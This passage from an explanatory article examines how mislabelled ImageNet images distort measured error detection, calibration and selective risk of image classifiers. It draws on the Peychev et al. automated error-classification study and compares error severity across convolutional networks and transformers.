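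This could penalise accurate networks most, because wrong labels make up a larger share of their apparent errors. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports an expert review of 676 apparent mistakes by ViT-3B, a very large vision transformer, in which 298 (44%) were correct or ambiguous answers or had faulty labels.

Wrong labels can lower a network's measured AUROC, which is an average over all errors. Suppose two networks each have an AUROC of 0.90 on their real errors and 0.50 on false errors, where only the label is at fault, because their confidence on false errors looks just like their confidence on correct answers. If 28% of one network's errors are false, its measured AUROC is 0.72 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.50 = 0.79. If 44% of the other's are false, its measured AUROC is 0.72, although it ranks its real errors just as well.

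The real penalty is probably smaller. Mislabelled pictures are often confusing, so networks may be less confident about them. Networks also learn patterns in the benchmark's labelling and sometimes repeat its mistakes. Guo's figures imply that the ResNet-50 gave the benchmark's wrong label for more than a third of the mislabelled images, and these answers were scored as correct.

Wrong labels also distort measured calibration and selective risk. Suppose a network is 95% confident on a group of images and names the right object in 95% of them. If one label in twenty is wrong, its measured accuracy falls to about 90% and it looks overconfident. Temperature scaling on those labels would lower its confidence unnecessarily. If wrong labels make 2% of a network's most confident answers look like errors, its measured accuracy on those answers can't reach 99%, however good the network is.

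Correcting the labels changes the order of models by accuracy only slightly. Guo rescored the classifiers on images from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images selected because models misclassified them, and found that 32% of its ImageNet images had no correct label. With strict corrections, the best model gained 1.0 point and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. The order by error detection could change more, since it depends on which images count as errors as well as how many. Recomputing AUROC and AURC with the corrected labels would show whether it does.

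Label errors seem to affect ImageNet-A less, even though it was also built from images that a model got wrong. People checked the images afterwards, and a single annotator found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample, roughly the rate in ImageNet itself. Label errors are therefore unlikely to be the main reason networks do badly on ImageNet-A.

### The mistakes that remain

Peychev and colleagues built an automatic system to sort the errors of 962 models by type. Up to 60% of a model's apparent errors came from naming another object in the picture, such as a barn behind an ox. A network may divide its probability between the objects in such a picture, which would lower its confidence even when its answer is reasonable.

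After the system accepted any object in the picture as a correct answer, confusions between similar classes were the largest group of remaining errors. They made up to 88% of those errors on animals and other organisms, and up to 50% on man-made objects. Misleading context caused other errors, such as predicting "ski" for a ski mask pictured in the mountains. The system treats any error it can't explain as a severe failure.

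Severe failures became a smaller share of errors as accuracy rose. For man-made objects, this share fell about three times as fast above 80% top-1 accuracy as below it. Selective risk does not reflect this improvement when it counts all errors alike.

The system is only a rough guide to individual errors. On ViT-3B, it left 62 of 378 errors unexplained, though human experts had explained all of them. On the other 316, its explanation matched the experts' 73% of the time.

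Among equally accurate models, architecture made little difference to how severe the mistakes were. Peychev and colleagues compared 28 convolutional networks with 79 transformers, all highly accurate and trained on at least 50 million images. As accuracy rose, the share of severe failures fell slightly faster for transformers on organisms and slightly faster for convolutional networks on man-made objects. Pretraining data had a clearer effect, as severe failures fell faster in models trained on larger datasets.
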